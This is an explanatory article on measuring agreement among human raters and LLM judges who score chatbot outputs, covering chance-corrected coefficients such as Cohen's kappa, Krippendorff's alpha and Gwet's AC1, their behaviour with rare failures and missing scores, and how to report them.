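# Inter-annotator agreement when several raters, human and LLM, score model outputs

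## Raters, judges and the labels they share

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Much of the method comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Klaus Krippendorff devised one of the standard measures, alpha. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he applies it to any case where two or more methods produce data about the same objects and someone has to decide how much to trust the data.

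A chatbot's answer to an open question usually has no answer key, so developers rely on scores from people and, increasingly, from a second language model prompted to grade. If two careful raters score the same answer differently, a small gap between two chatbots' average scores may reflect who rated the answers. Researchers have often not checked whether raters agree. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of work on text generation in which only 18% of 135 papers included any analysis of agreement.

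### A chatbot, three people and a judge

*Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots should respond to health misinformation, used three human raters and a language model to score a chatbot's responses. The human raters, all PhD students in health informatics, learned the scoring scheme on ten practice samples, then rated the responses through separate links, without discussion. Afterwards they went over the largest disagreements with a domain expert. The researchers averaged the three human ratings and compared the average with the language model's scores.

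A *rater* is anyone or anything that gives a score, and a *judge* is a rater that is a language model. An *item* is one output together with its prompt and the scoring instructions. The instructions are part of the item because rewording them can change the question the rater is answering.

The written description is the *rubric*, and each thing it asks about is a *criterion*. A rubric can ask for one overall score or one score per criterion. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) prefer a score per criterion, partly because this shows which criteria are unreliable. In *Ask or Answer*, agreement was weakest on whether a response was grounded in the user's personal situation, both among the three people and between the people and the judge.

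A poor rubric can cause low agreement. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how models clarify scientific computing tasks, the annotator first scored five practice cases. Where those scores differed from the expected ones, the researchers rewrote the rubric and kept the expected scores.

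Raters also have to work separately, or their agreement means less. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed people the LLM judge's reasoning whenever its verdict differed from theirs. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is a reason for some caution about *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants in multi-speaker conversations, because its human annotators saw the judge's written evidence before giving their own labels.

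### Kinds of score

The simplest score is pass or fail. On an *ordered scale*, such as "not helpful", "slightly", "moderately" and "very helpful", raters one step apart agree more closely than raters three steps apart. Other categories have no order. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Its six criteria include factual accuracy (pass or fail), helpfulness (the four steps above) and length ("too brief", "too verbose" or "just right"). "Too brief" and "too verbose" both score zero, but two raters who split between them are not close to agreeing.

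With a *pairwise preference*, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues used both this format and single scores. They noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots, while single scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift more if the judge model changes.

A rater may give an item several labels. An answer can be outdated, padded and condescending, and a rater who can choose only one fault has to leave out the others. The labels that one rater gives one item form a *label set*, and the full list that raters can choose from is the *label inventory*. CHARM-100 contains many answers with mixed qualities, such as answers that are factually wrong but naturally written, or helpful but far too long.

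### Two senses of overlap

"Overlap" has two meanings here. Raters overlap when they score the same items, while labels overlap when more than one of them can be true of the same output. A project can have either kind without the other. Suppose Ana labels an answer "outdated" and "too long", and Ben labels it only "outdated", so their label sets match in part. Ana and Ben overlap as raters because both labeled the answer, and the labels overlap because an answer can have both faults.

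We can calculate agreement between raters only if they score some of the same answers. In the invented grid below, the criterion is whether every factual claim in the answer is correct. The LLM judge scores all eight answers, each person scores only some, and a dash marks an answer the rater did not score.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Judge | Human pairs | Human pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
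| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | pass | fail | – | pass | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | fail | fail | fail | pass | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | – | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | pass | – | – | pass | 0 | – |
| 6 | – | – | fail | fail | 0 | – |
| 7 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | – | – | – | pass | 0 | – |

If *m* people score an answer, they form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. The grid holds 11 human pairs, and 8 of them agree, so the *observed agreement* among the people is 8/11, or 73%.

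Answers 5 and 6 add nothing to that figure. Ana passed answer 5, but Ben didn't score it, so her score gives no evidence about whether he would have passed it too. It still counts towards the chatbot's pass rate, so a project can have thousands of labels and very little evidence about agreement.

If the judge counts as a rater, the same two answers become *shared items*, meaning items with scores from two or more raters. Each of the 15 human scores can then be compared with a judge score, and 10 match (67%). But that 67% is calculated from seven answers, while the 73% agreement among people is calculated from five. On those five, the judge matches 8 of 13 human scores (62%). Answer 8 has only the judge's score, so neither calculation includes it.

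Real data also have missing labels. In *MSI-Bench*, 11 people produced 869 labels that covered 458 of 472 pass-or-fail checks, but only 340 checks had two or more independent human labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier reused the human votes from the Zheng study, where each of some 2,400 comparisons had between zero and five human ratings, and could use 761 of those comparisons.

Some studies plan the overlap in advance. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines how chatbots react when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. On those 100, their labels matched 77.5% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, divided 90 responses among three pairs of people, 30 to a pair. Every response therefore has two human labels, but people in different pairs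 share no items, so a direct comparison between people could not reveal whether one pair was stricter than the rest. *SCICONVBENCH* had a single expert label 80 cases, so it compares the judge with one expert and gives no estimate of how much two experts would agree.

### Accuracy, correlation and consistency

In the grid, all three people failed answer 3 and the judge passed it. Despite agreeing, the three people may all be wrong, perhaps because the answer contains a true claim that most readers would doubt.

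Judges can share errors too. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, two chatbots were asked how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One gave the correct answer, 19, and the other answered 20 and showed its working. The judge, GPT-4, was told to solve the problem itself first, but it repeated the second chatbot's faulty working and chose that chatbot as the winner. GPT-4 answered 19 when asked the question separately. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but a second judge that made the same mistake would still agree with the first one completely.

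Agreement between raters puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. Suppose a pass-or-fail question has a right answer and two raters agree on 80% of items. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 20%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. It could be as low as 10% if both are wrong whenever they agree. Measuring their actual accuracy requires an independent source of truth, which human labels do not automatically provide. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the "ground truth" field in their own dataset is a working reference that nobody has independently adjudicated.

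Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. If a person scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect but the two never agree. A milder case occurred on CHARM-100, where one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, ranked the conversations much as the reference labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But its overall scores ran 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and it chose the exact reference label on the four ordered criteria only 38% to 58% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing the better of two chatbots, provided the judge inflates both scores equally, but probably not for deciding whether a chatbot clears a fixed pass mark.

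An LLM judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine people's scores correlated at 0.97 with one another. Both judges are old and weak by current standards, and a weak model wrote all the answers, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current practice.

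A stronger judge, GPT-4o, showed the same gap between self-consistency and correlation with human scores in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025). The researchers had it score each answer five times and measured its self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. With a full rubric and a reference answer in the prompt, alpha was 0.908 and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. When the researchers removed both, alpha fell only slightly, to 0.896, while the correlation fell to 0.487.

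LLM judges don't always give the same verdicts when rerun, either. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on the MT-Bench comparisons and found alphas between 0.265 and 0.563. A developer can make a judge's verdicts identical across runs by turning off the randomness in its output, but this doesn't make them correct.

All of these figures come from samples, so a *bootstrap* is used to put an interval around them. It draws eight answers at random from the eight in the grid, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the agreement. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results after a few thousand repetitions. Each draw takes a whole answer with all its scores, because scores of the same answer are not separate evidence. Tiwari resampled the 300 answers 5,000 times and got an interval from 0.145 to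 0.405 around LLaMA's correlation of 0.275. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends bootstrapping for alpha because agreement data tend to be small and irregular and may have gaps. His version draws pairs of values instead of items.

### The MT-Bench study

The practice of comparing an LLM judge with people, and then people with each other, comes largely from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which also established the name "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result counted as a tie unless the same answer won both times.

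On the first turn, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random voting would have given 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge matches human preferences about as well as people match one another, and this result did much to make LLM judging respectable.

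The 85% agreement figure covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The rest were removed as ties, including every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. The paper also acknowledges that its figure for agreement between humans may be too low for a fair comparison. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of their three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

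Later work has questioned such comparisons more sharply. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's reanalysis of the MT-Bench votes, human voters had an accuracy of 0.827 against the majority vote but an alpha of only 0.478, because alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's agreement with the usual target, a single label pooled from several people, means little unless we know how well a person left out of the pool would have agreed with the others.

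## Chance-corrected agreement among several raters

Two raters who labeled answers without reading them would still agree on some, and they would agree more often if the rubric had fewer labels. Uneven label frequencies raise chance agreement even more. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

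Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement, and divide by the most that raters could have gained over chance:

coefficient = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two raters agree on 70% of items and chance would give 50%, they have achieved 20 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, so the coefficient is 0.40. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and anything worse is negative. Observed agreement is counted directly, but expected agreement depends on a model of how raters would behave if they agreed only by chance. Most common coefficients differ in that model.

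### Models of chance

Artstein and Poesio compare several models of chance agreement on one small example. Two raters sort 100 remarks from a dialogue into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 remarks and "request" for 50, and they disagree about the other 30. One rater uses "statement" 30 times in all and the other 40 times.

The simplest model of chance treats every label as equally likely, which gives an expected agreement of 0.5 for two labels and 1/*k* for *k* labels. Statisticians call the coefficient with this fixed baseline S or, for two labels, PABAK. A researcher could raise the coefficient by adding labels that nobody uses, because this lowers the expected agreement.

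*Scott's pi* estimates the chance of each label from both raters' pooled scores. The pooled share of statements is 35%, so expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. *Cohen's kappa* uses each rater's own shares instead, so expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

*AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s, estimates chance agreement differently. As Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, it assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a fair coin on others. Only the coin tosses can produce agreement by chance, and half of them do. Since nobody can see which items a rater guessed on, Gwet estimates the share of guesses from the balance of the labels, reasoning that an even mix may be a sign of guessing. If *p* is the pooled share of one label, the estimated share of guesses is 4*p*(1 − *p*). Expected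 agreement is half of that, 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.455 here.

The table applies each model to the 100 remarks. It also includes Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which extend Scott's approach to more raters.

| Coefficient | Model of chance | Expected agreement | Result | Number of raters | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (S, PABAK) | All labels equally likely | 0.500 | 0.400 | Any | Allowed, as the baseline does not depend on the scores |
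| Scott's pi | Pooled label shares | 0.545 | 0.341 | Two | Not allowed |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label shares | 0.540 | 0.348 | Two; later versions take more | Not allowed |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label shares | 0.545 | 0.341 | Any | Standard formula needs equal numbers of scores per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled label shares, drawn without replacement | 0.543 | 0.344 | Any | Allowed |
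| Gwet's AC1 | Coin tosses on an estimated share of items | 0.455 | 0.450 | Any | Allowed |

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace years of confusion to this choice of name. If a paper reports only "kappa" for three raters, readers can't tell which coefficient it used.

Pi and kappa are usually close, but they can differ when the judge is much stricter than the person. Suppose a person fails 20 of 100 answers, and the judge fails the same 20 plus 40 more. They agree on 60 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.29 and a pi of 0.17. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own failure rate rather than their average, so it attributes some of the disagreement caused by the judge's strictness to chance.

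Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for judging whether a different set of raters would reproduce the labels, since strictness that varies between raters makes labels harder to reproduce. They consider kappa useful for deciding how far to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. In their analogy, an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst seldom agree, but when both recommend buying, the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. The choice of coefficient matters less as raters are added. In an earlier study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio found that the two approaches never differed beyond the third decimal place.

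### Several raters, with gaps

Fleiss' kappa counts agreeing pairs of raters, as in the first section, but it calculates the share of pairs that agree on each output (1/3 for a two-to-one split) and then averages those shares. This requires only the number of raters who chose each label for an output, not which rater chose which label.

Krippendorff's alpha also uses pairs of scores but measures disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated with missing scores, which makes it a natural choice when people score overlapping batches. In the invented example below, three raters pass (P) or fail (F) six outputs, and a dash marks a missing score.

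| Output | Scores | Pairable scores | Contribution to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P P P | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | P P – | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | F F F | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | P F P | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | F F – | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | P – – | 0 | – |

Output 6 drops out because its only score has nothing to pair with. That leaves 13 pairable scores, seven passes and six fails.

Only output 4 contains a disagreement. Two of its three pairs of scores are mismatched, and counting each pair in both directions gives four mismatches. Dividing by the number of scores on that output minus one gives 4/2 = 2. This division gives every score the same total weight, however many raters an output had. It is part of the formula that Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021) apply to sound recordings in *What is the ground truth?* Observed disagreement is 2/13, or 0.154.

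Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 13 scores differ when we draw them at random, ignoring which output they came from. There are 13 × 12 = 156 ordered ways to draw two scores. A pass followed by a fail accounts for 7 × 6 = 42 of them, and a fail followed by a pass for another 42, so expected disagreement is 84/156, or 0.538. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.154/0.538 = 0.71. This version counts every mismatch equally, which suits unordered labels. For ordered scores and label sets, alpha can use distances that count some mismatches less than others.

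The three people who scored the eight answers in the first section's grid also gave 13 pairable scores, seven passes and six fails. Their expected disagreement is therefore the same, but their observed disagreement is 4/13, twice as high. Their 73% agreement corresponds to an alpha of only 0.43.

If the LLM judge joins the three people as a fourth rater, alpha rises slightly to 0.46, even though the judge passed an answer that all three people had failed. A single alpha for a mixed group mostly reflects agreement among the people, so it is a poor test of the judge. Alpha can also be calculated for several judges alone or for repeated runs of one judge, but these figures are not interchangeable with each other or with a mixed group's alpha. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three language models score 200 samples for each of its metrics, and alpha was only 0.42 on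 one metric, noise sensitivity. Yamauchi and colleagues found an alpha of 0.908 for GPT-4o across five runs of that single judge.

Software packages also differ in how they treat missing scores. In Gwet's method, an output with a single score counts towards expected agreement but not observed agreement, according to Real Statistics' *Gwet’s AC2 Basic Concepts*. For the six outputs above, AC1 is 0.75. Observed agreement also depends on how it is averaged. It is 82% if every pair counts equally, 85% if every score does (as in alpha) and 87% if every output does. The three figures are equal when all outputs have the same number of scores.

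Without gaps, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost the same number for pass-or-fail scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact relation, in which *N* is the number of items and *R* the number of raters:

alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) / (*N* × *R*)

With 100 items, three judges and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is higher by 0.0013. Reporting both adds nothing.

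### When failures are rare

The coefficients differ most when failures are rare, as they are for a good chatbot. Suppose two raters score 100 outputs and agree on 94 of them. Each rater marks five outputs as failures in the first column below and 50 in the second.

| | Failures rare | Failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail the output | 2 | 47 |
| Only the first rater fails it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater fails it | 3 | 3 |
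| Both pass it | 92 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Fixed 0.5 baseline | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When failures are rare, the agreement expected by chance under kappa is 0.905. Observed agreement of 94% exceeds that by 0.035 out of a possible 0.095, so kappa is 0.37. The same 94% gives a kappa of 0.88 when failures are common, because expected agreement is then only 0.5. Kappas from two topic areas with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare.

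Medical statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified. They show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the example, the first rater failed five outputs and the second failed two of those (40%). The 92 shared passes are weak evidence of careful rating, since two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would produce much the same result.

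Gwet thinks the fault lies in the expected agreement itself. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec and colleagues, 2017) explains that AC1's expected agreement, which is 0.095 in the example, can never exceed 0.5, however lopsided the labels, so high observed agreement cannot produce a very low coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a case study of nine clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorder that Gwet co-wrote, helped make AC1 popular in medicine. Yearly citations of Gwet's 2008 paper on the method rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021.

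The best evidence for AC1 comes from simulations. In *An Empirical Comparative Assessment of Inter-Rater Agreement of Binary Outcomes*, Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) simulated two raters who agreed on 80 of 100 items, with ten disagreements in each direction. They varied how the 80 agreements split between the two labels. Kappa averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.17, while AC1 averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They also simulated two to five raters scoring between 20 and 500 items. When the labels were balanced, AC1 and three multi-rater versions of kappa behaved almost identically. When one label was more common, AC1 varied less from sample to sample. They recommend AC1 because researchers rarely know in advance how common a label will be.

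Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 measures something else. The quantity 2*p*(1 − *p*) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same label shares *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. When observed agreement is fixed, kappa falls as labels become more lopsided, whereas AC1 rises.

In one example, two raters each give a positive rating to 90 of 100 items, and their ten negatives never coincide. They agree on 80 items, the fewest possible with those label shares. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

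This example is also the extreme case of the simulation by Konstantinidis and colleagues, with all 80 agreements on the same label. When the agreements are split evenly, with 40 on each label, kappa and AC1 are both 0.60. So as the raters go from usually recognizing the same negatives to never doing so, AC1 rises from 0.60 to 0.76. Some of the instability in kappa that the simulation recorded therefore reflected a real difference in how often raters recognized the same negatives.

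AC1 can also be high when raters score at random. If two raters each fail a random 5% of outputs, kappa is 0 on average, the fixed baseline gives 0.81 and AC1 gives about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note this property of both AC1 and the fixed baseline, but don't conclude that any one model of chance is right. In their example, engineers tick possible defects on an aircraft inspection checklist, where most boxes should stay empty and agreeing that a defect is absent is part of the job.

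There seems to be a strong case against using AC1 as the main figure in evaluations meant to catch failures. An AC1 of 0.93 adds almost nothing to an observed agreement of 94%, and it obscures that the raters mostly flagged different outputs. If agreement on passes also matters, a report can give agreement on passes and agreement on failures separately. In the example, the other rater matched 97% of "pass" scores and 40% of "fail" scores.

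Gwet's supporters have a point that kappa can be imprecise in small samples. In the rare-failure example, kappa depends on the eight outputs that at least one rater failed. The usual large-sample formula gives it a standard error of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 when failures are common. A kappa of 0.37 from these data could therefore reflect anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement. The remedy is to collect more failed outputs, because a steadier coefficient would not show whether the raters recognize failures.

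A rare label does not always produce a low coefficient, either. Martín-Morató and Mesaros had 133 students mark which of ten sounds they heard in 3,930 short recordings, with five listeners per recording. At least one listener reported a barking dog in only 177 recordings, yet alpha for barking was 0.713, the highest of the ten. Footsteps, reported by at least one listener in 2,560 recordings, had an alpha of 0.271. A bark is easier to recognize than faint footsteps in a busy square.

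### When nearly all scores are identical

If every rater passes every output, alpha is undefined because its formula divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement, and both are zero. The raters may have understood the rubric perfectly or passed everything out of habit, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

Just short of this point, alpha is defined, but a single score can change it from 0 to 1. Suppose two raters score 100 outputs, and the only fail among their 200 scores comes from the first rater. They agree on 99% of outputs, yet alpha is exactly 0. If the second rater also fails that output, alpha rises to 1. If the second rater fails a different output, alpha falls slightly below 0.

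A bootstrap gives some warning of this. When both raters fail the same single output, about 37% of the resamples will omit that output, which leaves alpha undefined. Software that discards those resamples without reporting it will give an interval from 1 to 1.

A similar problem arises when just one rater gives every item the same label. Rao and Callison-Burch consider a judge that always returns the negative label on a criterion where 90% of the true labels are negative. The judge is 90% accurate, but its kappa is 0 and its correlation with the true labels is undefined. They recommend marking undefined values as not available and reporting the counts, since dropping such criteria or entering a zero would distort any average.

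It is better to prevent the problem by planning the sample in advance. Krippendorff advises choosing a sample in which every label occurs often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Taken literally, this requires about 2,000 outputs when the failure rate is 5%, because two raters would both fail an output by chance only once in 400. Adding outputs that are likely to fail reduces the number needed, but the coefficient then describes the enriched sample and will usually be higher than for the chatbot's ordinary output.

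### Verbal labels and cut-offs

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word, often from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

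Content analysts have been stricter. They usually follow Krippendorff in treating values above 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and they cite a textbook's view that only 0.90 or above is acceptable to everyone.

Similar values can therefore be given quite different labels. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotations on 664 rubric items and described a kappa of 0.76 as "substantial". Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, called an alpha of 0.77 "moderate-to-fair". Labels can also be inconsistent within a single paper. *SCICONVBENCH* reports "substantial" agreement between its judges and a human on two headline metrics,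 but in the same sentence describes the kappa on one of them, 0.47 for both judges, as moderate.

The Landis and Koch labels are even less consistent when the coefficient changes. In the rare-failure example, the same 100 outputs would show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. Konstantinidis and colleagues largely agree, although they prefer AC1. In one of their simulations with unbalanced labels, a kappa of 0.6 corresponded to an AC1 of about 0.7, so a study with a pass mark of 0.65 would succeed or fail depending on the coefficient. They call for conversions between coefficients, but the conversion changes with prevalence.

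Artstein and Poesio doubt that a single threshold can suit every purpose, and they describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art". A decade of experience in computational linguistics had not settled the question. A significance test doesn't help much either, because agreement better than chance is a very low standard. Martín-Morató and Mesaros report Krippendorff's view that the acceptable level depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. An alpha of 0.7 might be enough for deciding which of two prompt drafts to develop further, but far too low for certifying that a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines.

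Comparing a judge's kappa with human agreement on the same task is more informative than placing it on a general scale, because human agreement gives a much better idea of what is achievable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) places its most human-like judges, with kappas from 0.781 to 0.816, on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect". It selected them by their distance from the human average of 0.801.

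### Reporting a coefficient

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on LLM judges and found that authors almost never presented their handling of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice. Their checklist has eleven points. Combined with the problems above, it suggests that a report of a single coefficient should include:

- who the raters were, whether they worked separately, and how many items had two or more scores
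- the kind of score, and any partial credit for near misses
- observed agreement and how often each rater used each label, preferably as a full table of counts
- the coefficient's exact name and an interval around it
- the number of ties, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" verdicts, and what happened to them
- whether the figure pools several criteria or averages their separate coefficients

The table of counts matters because kappa, AC1 and alpha don't change if the two raters swap places, so they can't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Adding correlations doesn't help. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are identical for pass-or-fail scores, so reporting all three only looks like additional evidence.

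If a paper gives both observed agreement and Cohen's kappa, a reader can recover expected agreement as (observed − kappa)/(1 − kappa). For the 664 rubric items, where observed agreement was 89.3%, expected agreement was 0.55, so lopsided labels did not inflate the result. For the weaker metric in *SCICONVBENCH*, where observed agreement was 71.2%, it was about 0.46. With two labels, expected agreement can fall below 0.5 only if one rater passed more than half of the cases and the other passed fewer than half. The judges and the human expert apparently applied different standards, though a reader can't tell from these two figures who was stricter.

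A "cannot assess" verdict differs from a score that is missing because the rater was never assigned the item. A judge may decline the hardest outputs, and if those verdicts are treated as missing, agreement on the rest will look better than it should. Counting them as fails leaves no gaps in the data but hides whether the judge was unsure or confident that the output failed. They can also be kept as a separate label, which requires deciding how serious a disagreement between "cannot assess" and a pass is. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a kappa of 0.7 means something different when a judge abstains on 40% of items than when it abstains on 5%.

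The rule of resampling whole outputs also applies when one output has scores for several criteria. The 664 rubric items came from only 100 model responses, so a bootstrap should draw from the 100 responses. Drawing from the 664 items would usually make the interval too narrow.

Menzner and Leidner rightly recommend naming the main coefficient before seeing the results and adding at least one other as a check, so that nobody can later pick the model of chance that gives the best result. For the rare-failure example, an adequate report might read: "Two people independently scored the same 100 outputs as pass or fail, with no abstentions. They agreed on 94. Both failed the same two outputs, and each failed three that the other passed. Cohen's kappa, chosen in advance, was 0.37 (approximate 95% interval −0.03 to 0.77); AC1 was 0.93."

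## Credit for near misses on ordered scales

In their basic forms, kappa and alpha penalize a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5, which makes little sense on most rubrics. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models command 30 languages, raters scored translations from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the key meaning survived in full, a 4 that it mostly survived with a minor loss of detail, and a 1 that it is substantially absent. Two raters who give 4 and 5 both think the translation is good, whereas if they give 1 and 5, one of them has probably misread the sentence or the rubric.

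### Linear and quadratic weights

*Weighted kappa* gives every disagreement a cost between 0 and 1. With *linear weights*, the cost is the gap between the two scores divided by the largest possible gap. *Quadratic weights* square that fraction. On a scale from 1 to 5, the costs are:

| Gap between scores | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
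| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient then compares the average cost with the cost that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost / average expected cost)

Under quadratic weights, one four-point gap counts as much as sixteen one-point gaps, and under linear weights as much as four. Rubrics rarely provide a reason to prefer one ratio to the other. Both schemes also treat the steps between adjacent scores as equal. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) mentions the objection that the difference between a 1 and a 2 on an essay may not equal that between a 4 and a 5.

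Quadratic weights usually give a higher figure than linear weights. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which the quadratic figure was higher in 19, and warns that researchers may choose lenient weights to inflate their results. *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) proved that this is always the case when raters never differ by more than one step. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale, agreed on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The choice of quadratic weights was fixed before anyone compared the ratings, and the paper reported all three values.

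Quadratic weighted kappa is also the most common agreement measure in studies of LLM essay grading, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It compares two raters. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which had three judges score investment rationales, calculated it for each pair of judges and averaged the three results.

### A judge that is one point too strict

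Suppose a person scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. How good this judge looks depends heavily on the measure used, because the measures capture different things.

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | How often are the two scores identical? |
| Within-one agreement | 100% | How often do they differ by at most one point? |
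| Pearson correlation | 1 | Do the scores rise and fall together in a straight line? |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 | How much smaller is the average gap than chance would give? |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | How much smaller is the average squared gap than chance would give? |
| Interval alpha | 0.71 | The same, if the raters are interchangeable |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.73 | The same, if only the order of the grades matters |
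| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | Do the raters agree once we ignore how strict each one is? |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Do the raters give the same scores, strictness included? |

*Within-one agreement* is the easiest of these measures to understand and the easiest to score well on. Two raters picking grades at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time on a three-point scale, 52% on a five-point scale and 28% on a ten-point scale, so the percentage means little without the length of the scale.

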